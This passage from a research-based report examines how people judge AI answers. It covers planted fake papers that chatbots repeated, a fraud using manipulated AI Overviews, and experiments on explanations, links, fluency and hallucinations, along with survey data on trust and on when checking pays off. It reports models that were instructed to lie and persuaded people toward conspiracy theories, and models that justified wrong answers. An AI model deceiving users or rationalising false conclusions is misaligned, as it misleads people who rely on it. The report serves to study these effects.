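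Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some chatbots suggested the condition to users who described only the symptoms. Some researchers also missed the warnings and cited one of the fake papers in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which retracted the article in March 2026. After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, several AI systems began to give corrected answers.

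The experiment shows that a few planted documents can be enough, but not how often this happens. An invented word is an easy case because at first nobody else had written about it, so a search could find only the fakes. If the false claim were about diabetes, a search would also find thousands of accurate pages. The same weakness affects other subjects with little coverage, such as a small company or a private individual.

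Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pass himself off as a professional American football player. He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. An Overview could look like independent evidence to someone checking a stranger's story, even if the stranger had planted its sources.

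### How little a working link shows

A working link rules out an invented web address, which is useful when a model answers from memory. When a model has searched the web, nearly all its links work, whether or not they support the claim. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, a link in a GPT-5.4 report had a 47.7% chance of supporting its claim. Practically all of the links worked, so finding that one worked didn't change that chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.1% of links worked, so finding that one worked raised the chance from 48.5% to about 51.5% (48.5/94.1).

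Glancing at the page to check its topic helps only a little more. Assuming every supporting page is on topic, the chance that an on-topic page supports the claim rises to about 51% for GPT-5.4 (47.7/93.7) and 60% for Gemini. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, it rises only from 77% to 80%. Search engines are good at finding pages on the right topic, so even an unsupported claim usually comes with a relevant page.

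Readers can only tell whether a source supports a claim by finding the passage that states it. The source on bixonimania did contain such a passage, so readers would also have had to notice its mention of Starfleet Academy, a fictional school from Star Trek, to realize that the source was unreliable.

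## What makes people believe an AI answer

Most people judge an AI answer by what they can see on the screen, such as how well it reads, how long it is, and whether it gives reasons or links, rather than by looking for a passage in a source that supports it. Researchers can measure the effect of one such feature by showing people comparable answers with and without it. The most important result is whether the effect differs between right and wrong answers. A feature that makes people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones helps them tell the two apart, but one that makes them accept more of both only makes them more trusting.

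### Fluent and conversational wording

AI answers usually read fluently whether they are right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) argue that readers fall back on superficial cues such as fluency when they lack the expertise to judge an explanation or don't make the effort. Their experiment varied other features, so it can't show how large the effect of fluency is.

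Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State found that a conversational style made people more likely to trust false information, even when it was "ridiculously wrong", as McVerry reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026). The experiment involved 477 adults and false health advice, according to the Russian newspaper Век in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026).

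Liao and Sundar think a conversational style weakens what they call the negative machine heuristic, people's tendency to assume that a machine lacks human intuition and judgment. Sundar adds that a chatbot's reply seems tailored to the person because, unlike a search result or a leaflet, it addresses the exact question they asked.

Findings conflict on whether a friendly tone makes people trust a chatbot's false answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to believe false statements. Politeness may leave readers room to disagree, while warmth may make disagreement feel unfriendly, but this is speculation.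 Until someone compares the two styles in one experiment, it isn't safe to conclude that a pleasant tone makes people more gullible.

### Explanations

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, which could help readers notice mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this in August 2024 with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI system.

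The researchers took the questions from two *National Geographic Kids* books of odd facts and kept 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know that. Its replies included an explanation, three links, both or neither. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' final answers that were right |
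|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

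Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. When answers had no links, explanations raised acceptance by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones. When answers had links, explanations raised it by 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 for wrong ones. Either increase for wrong answers would be weak evidence alone, but together they are fairly convincing evidence that explanations increase overreliance.

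Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without links, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. An explanation also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by asking GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, why a given answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model was justifying a conclusion it had been given, much as Claude did when researchers gave it a false hint about a math problem. Kim and colleagues say these explanations resembled what GPT-4o wrote when they simply asked it the question.

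When an AI explains its answer, many people take the explanation as an account of how the model reached that answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them saw its explanations this way to some degree. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may have little to do with how the model produced the answer. One participant with expert knowledge described ChatGPT's explanations as text trained to look like an explanation because people find explanations useful.

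Developers may still have reason to keep explanations. Suppose people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table while Theta's accuracy changed. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, explanations add 11.0*p* percentage points to the share of correct final answers because people accept more right answers, and subtract 4.6(1 − *p*) points because they accept more wrong ones. The net effect is positive whenever *p* is above about 30%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, explanations would raise the share of correct final answers from 65% to 75%. People would do better only because they accepted more answers, most of which were right. They would still accept more than 80% of the wrong ones.

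GPT-4o is now an old model, but the same pattern has appeared with the newer GPT-5.1. In the used-car experiment, people who saw separate verdicts and explanations accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in the Theta experiment contradicted themselves. The reply about Brazil said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

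So contradictions made people more careful, but they still accepted the answer about 70% of the time, close to the 73% of wrong answers that people accepted with no explanation. The evidence for the effect of contradictions is also weaker than the comparison in the table, because the researchers didn't add them at random. They occurred on three particular questions, which people may have found easier to doubt for other reasons.

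A contradiction in an explanation is good evidence that the answer is wrong, since none of the 12 explanations for right answers contained one. A consistent explanation is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, since only 12 of the 21 consistent explanations supported right answers. Finding no contradiction should therefore have raised a participant's confidence from 50% to only 57%.

People can become more alert to contradictions in an answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 604 people. Some watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Other groups saw a video that presented them as tools or as companions, or no video. The video about machines made people less likely to rely on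 answers that contradicted themselves. This alertness helps only when the flaw is visible in the text. Chen and colleagues summarise the earlier Theta results by saying that people are largely sensitive to whether an answer is consistent, but less so to whether it is correct.

### Length and implied confidence

A language model often has some internal indication of whether its answer is right, but the reader sees only the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information the words convey.

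The researchers first measured the model's confidence in its answers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether the answer it had just given was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not this probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

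The researchers then compared people's confidence with the model's in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Closing the first gap would not by itself close the second, since a well-calibrated reader may still not know which answers to doubt.

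When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. The model's own confidence was also a better guide to which answers to doubt than people's judgments were. In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations with three lengths and three levels of stated confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and were better at telling which answers to doubt.

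The size of the overestimate is hard to interpret. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who were used to asking chatbots easier, everyday questions had reason to expect better, so some of their overconfidence may reflect the choice of questions. The effect of length doesn't have this problem, because the researchers varied length themselves. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all since replaced.

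Training is part of the reason AI models give long answers. Kim and colleagues point to research showing that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and developers use people's preferences to train their models. Post-training can therefore reward length even when it doesn't make answers more accurate.

### Links

A link lets readers check an answer, but it can also reassure people who never open it. In the largest experiment on this, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults, answers to nine searches, including how often adults need vaccines and whether more gun control increases or reduces crime. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, and some participants saw it with references and links while others saw it without them.

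Links in AI answers made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them with a friend. It made no difference whether the links were valid, broken, irrelevant or invented. The links had a stronger effect on people with less education.

Li and Aral also told some participants what share of users had found an answer helpful. They picked this figure at random, without regard to the answer, from either 65% to 95% or 5% to 35%. High figures raised trust and low ones reduced it.

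The experiment measured trust by asking people whether an answer seemed accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. It showed that invalid links can make an answer look better, but it didn't compare true answers with false ones, so it can't show whether links make people worse at telling the two apart.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked ChatGPT-4 ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some answers came with links, which were relevant pages from a Google search for some participants and random pages from somebody else's question for others. Answers without links averaged 7.73, those with one link 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The difference between one link and five was small enough to be due to chance.

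According to the paper's summary, even random links raised trust, but its detailed results are less clear. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points. Random links scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, so they raised trust by only 0.13 points, about a third as much. A difference that small could easily be chance.

It is also unclear why random links did worse. Each link appeared as a number, and participants saw its address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for fewer than 10% of the answers. If only people who saw the addresses could react to them, their ratings would have to fall by about 2.7 points to lower the average by 0.27. But answers whose random links people had checked still averaged 7.55, which is 0.6 below the average for all answers with links. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between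 the two groups, which had 87 and 110 members. The analysis treated every rating as independent, although each person gave about ten, so it overstated how certain such differences were.

Li and Aral's experiment was much larger and is better evidence that even useless links raise trust. Both studies seem to conflict with the Theta experiment, in which links made people accept fewer wrong answers. When no explanation was given, links cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%.

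Two differences probably explain this. Kim and colleagues used links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the answer was wrong, so readers could find the mistake by opening them. Among people who saw links beside a wrong answer, those who opened at least one reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. People who open links may be more careful in general, but 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when its links contradicted it.

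The experiments also measured different things. Kim and colleagues recorded which answers people accepted, while the other two recorded how much people trusted them. The results agree on how people felt. When Theta's answer was wrong and had no explanation, links raised participants' average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though fewer of them accepted Theta's answer.

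The benefit that Kim and colleagues found is probably larger than people would get from many real AI answers. In their experiment, wrong answers often came with an accurate source that contradicted them. In everyday use, the linked page may not mention the claim, or may be where the mistake came from, as with the fake papers on bixonimania.

### Details that look like evidence

A false claim can also be convincing because it supplies a reason. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered studies, with 295 and 242 people, on how this affects a decision. Participants read standard information about medicines, then an AI reply with hallucinations of varying severity, and then chose a medicine.

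In the first study, stronger hallucinations changed how people understood a risk and how they weighed how quickly a medicine works against how long it lasts. They also made people more confused about which source each claim came from. This confusion was worst for invented explanations of how one thing causes another.

In the second study, participants explained their choice aloud. Those who received stronger hallucinations used more of the false content in their reasoning, questioned it less and relied less on the original information. When they later recalled the interaction, they were also worse at identifying where claims had come from. Stronger hallucinations had a more limited effect on what participants later told others.

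These participants had an advantage over most chatbot users because they had seen reliable information before the AI reply. An invented mechanism may be easy to absorb because it connects facts a person already accepts, so it soon feels like part of their own reasoning. Confusion about the source makes the mistake harder to undo, because someone who learns that a chatbot was unreliable can discard its claims only if they remember which ones came from it.

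False details can also change beliefs in longer conversations. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

The models substantially changed people's beliefs, both toward and away from conspiracy theories, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy theory. However, arguments against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

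When the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, the models' arguments for conspiracy theories became far less effective. The models could presumably still write fluent prose, so style alone can't explain why the earlier arguments worked. False details seem to account for much of the persuasion, which fits earlier findings that language models persuade people with a lot of relevant evidence. Ordinary users don't ask a model to mislead them, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every such request. But an accidental falsehood is as hard for a reader to detect as a deliberate one if both come with equally specific support.

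### Why these cues mislead readers

Fluency, length, explanations, references and specific details have long been good reasons to believe a human author. Writing a detailed explanation usually requires some knowledge of the subject, and finding references takes time, so a careless or ignorant author is less likely to do either. But a language model produces all of these features as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

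The usual rule for updating a probability shows how much this matters. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, and a cue changes them as follows:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose that half of the answers from a group of people are right, and that 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones come with a detailed explanation. An answer with an explanation then has an 80% chance of being right. If a chatbot is also right half the time but explains every answer, the chance stays at 50%, and a reader who trusts its explanations as much as a person's will be 30 percentage points too confident. An explanation can still be informative if the reader knows enough to judge it, but people often ask a chatbot because they lack that knowledge.

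Psychological research gives some support to this account. Kim and colleagues cite findings that people can be persuaded by explanations with little content, or with content experts consider irrelevant, and that superficial features have more influence when people lack time or knowledge. Some of their own participants also described using such cues. In the final questionnaire, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and 29 when it gave no links. One called missing links "a red flag". Rejecting answers without links would have worked badly in the experiment, since the researchers left out links as often from right answers as from wrong ones.

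Still, the experiments mostly show that the cues have an effect, not that people learned to respond to them from human authors. Readers also don't rely on the cues alone. Some noticed contradictions, and some changed their minds after opening a source. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted the same words less when they believed that AI had produced them.

What readers already believe may matter more than any feature of the answer. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. The main predictors of how credible people found the exchange were their acceptance of the scientific consensus, their attention to climate change, their age and their experience with ChatGPT. People also tended to find conversations with more positive wording and richer content more credible, but Wang did not assign the wording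 at random, so something else about those conversations could explain the link. Ding and colleagues found that people gave higher trust ratings to answers to political questions, and suggest that people often phrase such questions to fit what they already think.

Most of the experiments on explanations, length and links used models from 2024 or earlier. The effects depend on readers as well as models, so they may persist as models improve, as the used-car experiment with GPT-5.1 suggests. But Theta was wrong half the time, while the best current models are right far more often on most questions, so readily accepting their answers does less harm on average. Higher accuracy doesn't help people find the remaining errors, and someone who has seen many right answers in a row may have less reason to look for them.

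## Why people distrust AI answers, and why many use them anyway

Participants in experiments tend to accept most of the AI answers they read, but most people do not say they trust AI when pollsters ask. This is partly because pollsters ask about AI in general, while experimenters ask about a specific answer.

### What people tell pollsters

Between 17 and 23 February 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% said yes. When Pew asked about the AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% said they read them, so at least 11% of adults read AI answers without using a chatbot.

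Pew asked only people who don't use chatbots about accuracy. Of these, 45% said "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason for not using them, and another 30% called it a minor one. More people cited lack of interest (60%) and worry about personal information (54%) as major reasons.

An earlier Pew survey, from 20 to 26 October 2025, did ask users about accuracy, though only for health. Among people who ever got health information from chatbots, 18% rated it extremely or very accurate, 58% somewhat accurate, and 23% not too or not at all accurate (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*).

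The Reuters Institute (2026), a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, bases its annual *Digital News Report* on a YouGov survey, this year of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that report, gives the share who trust news from AI chatbots as 20%, against 37% who trust most news most of the time. Among chatbot users the share was 44%, and among everyone else 17%. About 10% of respondents use a chatbot for news each week. If these are the users in question, the two rates average out to the reported 20%, and 100 respondents divide like this:

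| | Trust news from chatbots | Don't express trust |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news weekly | 4 | 6 |
| Don't | 15 | 75 |

More than half of the users don't say they trust what they use, though some may have no firm view. Still, people who trust chatbot news are about three times as likely to use it as people who don't (22% against 7%). The pattern is similar across countries. The UK had the lowest use of any market, at 4%, and Press Gazette reports that only 6% of people there trust chatbots' answers. These figures don't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use.

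The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* covers AI in general rather than chatbots. Its researchers worked with the accountancy firm KPMG and surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 66% used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it without being willing to trust it.

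### Grounds for distrust

People distrust AI answers for several reasons, and some of these have little to do with whether the answers are right.

Catching a chatbot in a mistake shows that it can be wrong, but is only weak evidence of how often. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. A person who asks it one question a day has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer within a year. If it is right only 90% of the time, the chance is nearly 100%. Almost every regular user of either chatbot could therefore describe an error, so one such report is little help in telling the two chatbots apart. People also notice only the errors they know enough to spot.

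Other people object that they can't see where a claim came from. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. One in five suggested that language models should consistently cite sources. A missing source leaves the reader with nothing to check, which is a fair reason to give the claim less weight. But it is evidence against the claim only if the system normally gives a source when it has one.

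In Pew's February survey, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This may be a good reason to keep medical records out of a chatbot, but it is a reason to doubt an answer's accuracy mainly when the company has a stake in it, such as when the question is about the company's own products. Distrust of the companies also does little to predict who uses chatbots. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in the companies (65% against 53%), yet almost equal shares use chatbots (50% and 49%).

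Some people would object to AI even if its answers were always accurate, because they expect it to harm society or want to do their own thinking. One non-user told Ryser and colleagues, "You are allowed to use your brain more yourself". Yet the age group most likely to expect harm also uses chatbots the most. Among Americans under 30, 48% expect AI to harm society and 66% use chatbots, compared with 35% and 23% of those over 65. But people's attitudes to AI are also linked to how they use it. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 21% of those more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those more excited (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Attitudes seem to matter, but young people's familiarity with new technology probably outweighs their pessimism about it.

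More accurate models should reduce distrust caused by wrong answers, but there is no reason to expect them to change the minds of people who distrust the companies or prefer to think for themselves.

### When people abandon a machine and when they prefer it

Psychologists studied reactions to machine error before chatbots existed. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants watch forecasts being made by a statistical model, a person, both, or neither. Some experiments involved predicting how well business school applicants would do. Participants then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it beat the person. People lost confidence faster in a model than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

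Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found a seemingly opposite effect in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph or how popular a song would become, and then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people.

The two results are fairly compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found came from seeing them. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and made less accurate estimates as a result.

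Chatbot users seldom get the kind of feedback that produced aversion in the laboratory. A forecast can be checked against the outcome, but a person who asks about the history of a bridge may never learn that the date was wrong. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% of users were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. People may keep appreciating a chatbot that makes many errors if they don't notice them. This may be one reason why frequent users think better of chatbots. In Pew's October survey, 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. However, this difference could also arise because people who were impressed from the start use chatbots more.

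### Labelling text as AI-written

Labelling a text as AI-generated can make readers doubt it before they have seen any error in it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written the whole headline without supervision.

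Such a label doesn't help readers tell true statements from false ones. If nine in ten labelled statements are true, and the label makes people reject an extra 3% of the true ones and an extra 3% of the false ones, they reject nine additional true statements for every additional false one.

Labels have had less consistent effects on advice. In *People Devalue Generative AI's Competence but Not Its Advice* (2023), Böhm and colleagues found that readers who knew AI had written some advice thought the author less competent, but did not think less of the advice and were just as willing to follow it. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde found that participants were less willing to follow medical advice if they thought AI was involved. Perhaps people apply their general doubts more readily when their health is at stake.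 Far fewer people used chatbots at the time of both experiments, so the effects may be different now.

### After meeting a hallucination

Ryser and colleagues give the most direct account of how users react to false answers in daily life. Their online survey ran from 6 December 2024 to 8 January 2025 and asked mostly open-ended questions. Of the 192 participants, 187 had used language models, and 68% of these said they had encountered hallucinations. Trust had not changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20% and significantly for 31%.

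Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context, rather than to general mistrust. The survey answers are better evidence against general mistrust than for adjustment to context. Hardly anyone described giving up on ChatGPT, and one participant had become "a bit suspicious" without using it any less. But only 11% described deliberately varying their trust with the situation, while about half reported losing some trust overall. The 49% may also include people who had never noticed a hallucination. Some of those who lost trust did so during the survey, when they saw the researchers' example of a hallucination.

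The participants who did vary their trust mostly went by what was at stake. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. These percentages make sense as a description of how willing the participant was to rely on an answer, but not of its accuracy, which doesn't change with how much the reader cares about it. As with the Indian health workers' chatbot, whether to act on an answer depends partly on the harm a wrong one would do. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time can reasonably accept its film recommendation but not its dose of medicine, even though they trust it equally in both cases.

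Going by the stakes alone doesn't identify the answers most likely to be wrong. Another participant also considered how complex a question was and whether they knew the subject. Complexity can affect the risk of error, and knowing the subject can help a person notice mistakes.

The study's sample and method limit how far its results apply. Participants were recruited through a university's channels, LinkedIn and emails, and they reported their own behaviour at a single point in time. Some contradicted themselves, saying they checked everything but also that they relied on AI summaries without question.

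### Why people use what they don't trust

An experiment at the University of California, San Diego, is a popular example of people relying on AI despite their doubts. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes how 70 people read either original product reviews or chatbot summaries of such reviews. After positive summaries, people said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% after the original reviews. The chatbots had changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases.

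The gap is hard to attribute to chance, even in so small a group, but it doesn't show people overcoming their distrust of AI. The Live Science article doesn't mention whether the readers knew that AI had written the summaries, or whether they trusted AI. Nobody bought anything, and the experiment apparently included no human-written summaries for comparison, which might also have left out the complaints that make a reader hesitate. The 60% hallucination rate in the headline comes, according to the article, from chatbots answering questions about the reviews, not from the summaries people read. The experiment is better evidence that summarising can change a decision without the reader noticing.

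The surveys are better evidence that many people use AI without trusting it. Convenience is an obvious reason, but Pew's October ratings suggest it isn't the only one. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 39% of those who used chatbots for news said chatbots were faster than other ways of getting it. In Pew's June survey, 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and most of them (28% of all adults) named speed. The table shows the share of each source's users who gave it one of the top two ratings in Pew's October survey.

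| | AI chatbots | Major health websites | Health care providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient | 48% | 59% | 49% |
| Easy to understand | 41% | 42% | 55% |
| Accurate | 18% | 48% | 65% |
| Personalised | 23% | about 10% or less | 52% |

Different people rated each source, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but chatbots were rated no higher than doctors on any measure and higher than websites only on personalisation. Unlike websites, chatbots can answer follow-up questions, and asking these was the most common use of chatbots for news in 33 of the 45 markets where the Reuters Institute asked. Doctors can answer them too, but seeing a doctor costs money. In June, 22% of adults said they used chatbots for health partly because they were cheap or free, and 18% did so for information they felt uncomfortable talking about. The October survey found that 32% of people without health insurance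 got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, against 21% of those with insurance. The difference remained after Pew accounted for age, income and other factors. Some of these people may use a chatbot they only partly trust because they would otherwise get no advice.

Low stakes explain other uses. Ryser and colleagues' participants said they relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but not for important ones, and only 1% of the Reuters Institute's respondents called AI their main source of news. This explanation works less well for health, since a quarter of American adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

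A third possibility is that people doubt AI in general but don't apply that doubt to particular answers. Böhm and colleagues' result fits this well, since their readers rated the author lower but still accepted the advice. So do the participants who claimed to check everything but accepted summaries without checking. A general doubt doesn't give readers a reason to reject any particular sentence, and the sentence may come with an explanation and a link that seem to justify it. There is less evidence for this explanation than for convenience, because few studies have measured people's general trust in AI and then observed how the same people used particular answers.

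### The cost of rejecting right answers

Distrust also causes mistakes, and these are easy to overlook. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research gave up money by betting on the worse forecaster, and professionals in Logg and colleagues' research became less accurate by discounting good advice. People in the used-car experiment also rejected some of GPT-5.1's correct advice.

How much harm distrust does depends on what people use instead of the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time on some kind of question. Someone whose own guesses are right 70% of the time will get 20 fewer correct answers in every 100 by ignoring it, while someone with a reference book that is right 98% of the time will get 8 more. Distrust therefore does a lot of harm to a person with no doctor and very little to a person with a good one, unless the chatbot's wrong answers are much more harmful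 than other mistakes.

The harm from rejecting correct AI answers is rarely recorded. When a court finds that a lawyer has cited an invented case, it may name the lawyer, and the incident goes on a public list. Nobody keeps a list of lawyers who ignored a real precedent that a chatbot had found, or of patients who dismissed a chatbot's correct suggestion to see a doctor. The public record of AI mistakes therefore consists almost entirely of wrong answers that people accepted, and anyone who judges the risks from it will overlook the harm from rejecting correct ones.

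Distrust is also harder to correct by experience. People who accept a wrong answer sometimes find out when it causes trouble, but those who ignore a right one usually don't learn that it was right. In February, 67% of Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that they were unlikely to try one in the next 12 months. They probably won't test their views of chatbots' accuracy, even as the models improve.

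## When people check, and whether warnings and confidence signals help

Most people do better if they check an AI answer only when the likely benefit justifies the effort. Checking every answer uses up much of the time the AI saved, and people who never check accept every error that isn't obvious on the screen.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile when

cost of checking < chance of error × loss if wrong × chance the check catches it

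The right-hand side is the loss the check prevents on average. The examples below use invented figures for a person who values their time at £18 an hour, or 30p a minute.

| Answer and check | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Chance the check catches it | Average loss prevented | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film's director, on a film database | 5% | £0.10 | 95% | less than £0.01 | £0.30 |
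| A museum's opening hours, on its website | 5% | £15 | 90% | £0.68 | £0.30 |
| The same opening hours, by asking the chatbot again | 5% | £15 | 10% | £0.08 | £0.10 |
| A child's dose of medicine, by phoning a pharmacist | 1% | £10,000 | 95% | £95 | £3.00 |

The dose is by far the answer most worth checking, even though it is the least likely to be wrong. Asking the chatbot again takes only 20 seconds but isn't worth it, because a model often repeats its mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra repeated almost all of its errors on Humanity's First Exam.

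The rule is hard to apply because people can seldom tell how likely an answer is to be wrong. They may also ignore losses that fall on someone else. The English prosecutor who relied on a non-existent judgment could have looked for it in a few minutes, but any harm from the mistake would have fallen on the child.

Checking can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

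### Why better models may leave as many errors undetected

As models improve, the chance of error falls and checking becomes less worthwhile. A check stops being worth its cost when the chance of error drops below

cost of checking ÷ (loss if wrong × chance the check catches it)

If a check costs 30p, a wrong answer costs £5 and the check catches 80% of errors, checking saves money on average when the error rate is above 0.30/(5 × 0.8), or 7.5%. Someone who follows this rule will check every answer from a model that is wrong 12% of the time and none from a model that is wrong 2% of the time. The table shows the results for 100 answers.

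| | Wrong answers | Caught | Undetected | Cost of checks | Cost of undetected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% wrong, all checked | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | £30 | £12 | £42 |
| 2% wrong, none checked | 2 | 0 | 2 | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| 2% wrong, all checked | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | £30 | £2 | £32 |

A person whose checks catch 80% of errors will miss 2.4 of the 12 errors a model makes in 100 answers. If they switch to a model that makes one-sixth as many errors and stop checking, the number they miss falls only from 2.4 to 2. If the better model had an error rate of 3%, they would miss 3. With checks this effective, a person who stops checking will miss more errors than before unless the error rate falls by more than four-fifths.

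Someone who pays for both the checks and the mistakes is still sensible to stop checking, since it costs £10 instead of £32. A client or patient who bears the mistakes but never paid for the checks gains little, because almost as many errors reach them as before. The example exaggerates the effect, since few people go from checking everything to checking nothing. The real effect depends on how much people check now and how quickly they stop as models improve.

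### Who checks

Yazan and colleagues also recorded how people checked answers in their experiment comparing a warm chatbot with a neutral one. They recruited 199 adults online and gave each six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared beside an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were right. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a Google search or use any other source, including other AI systems. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

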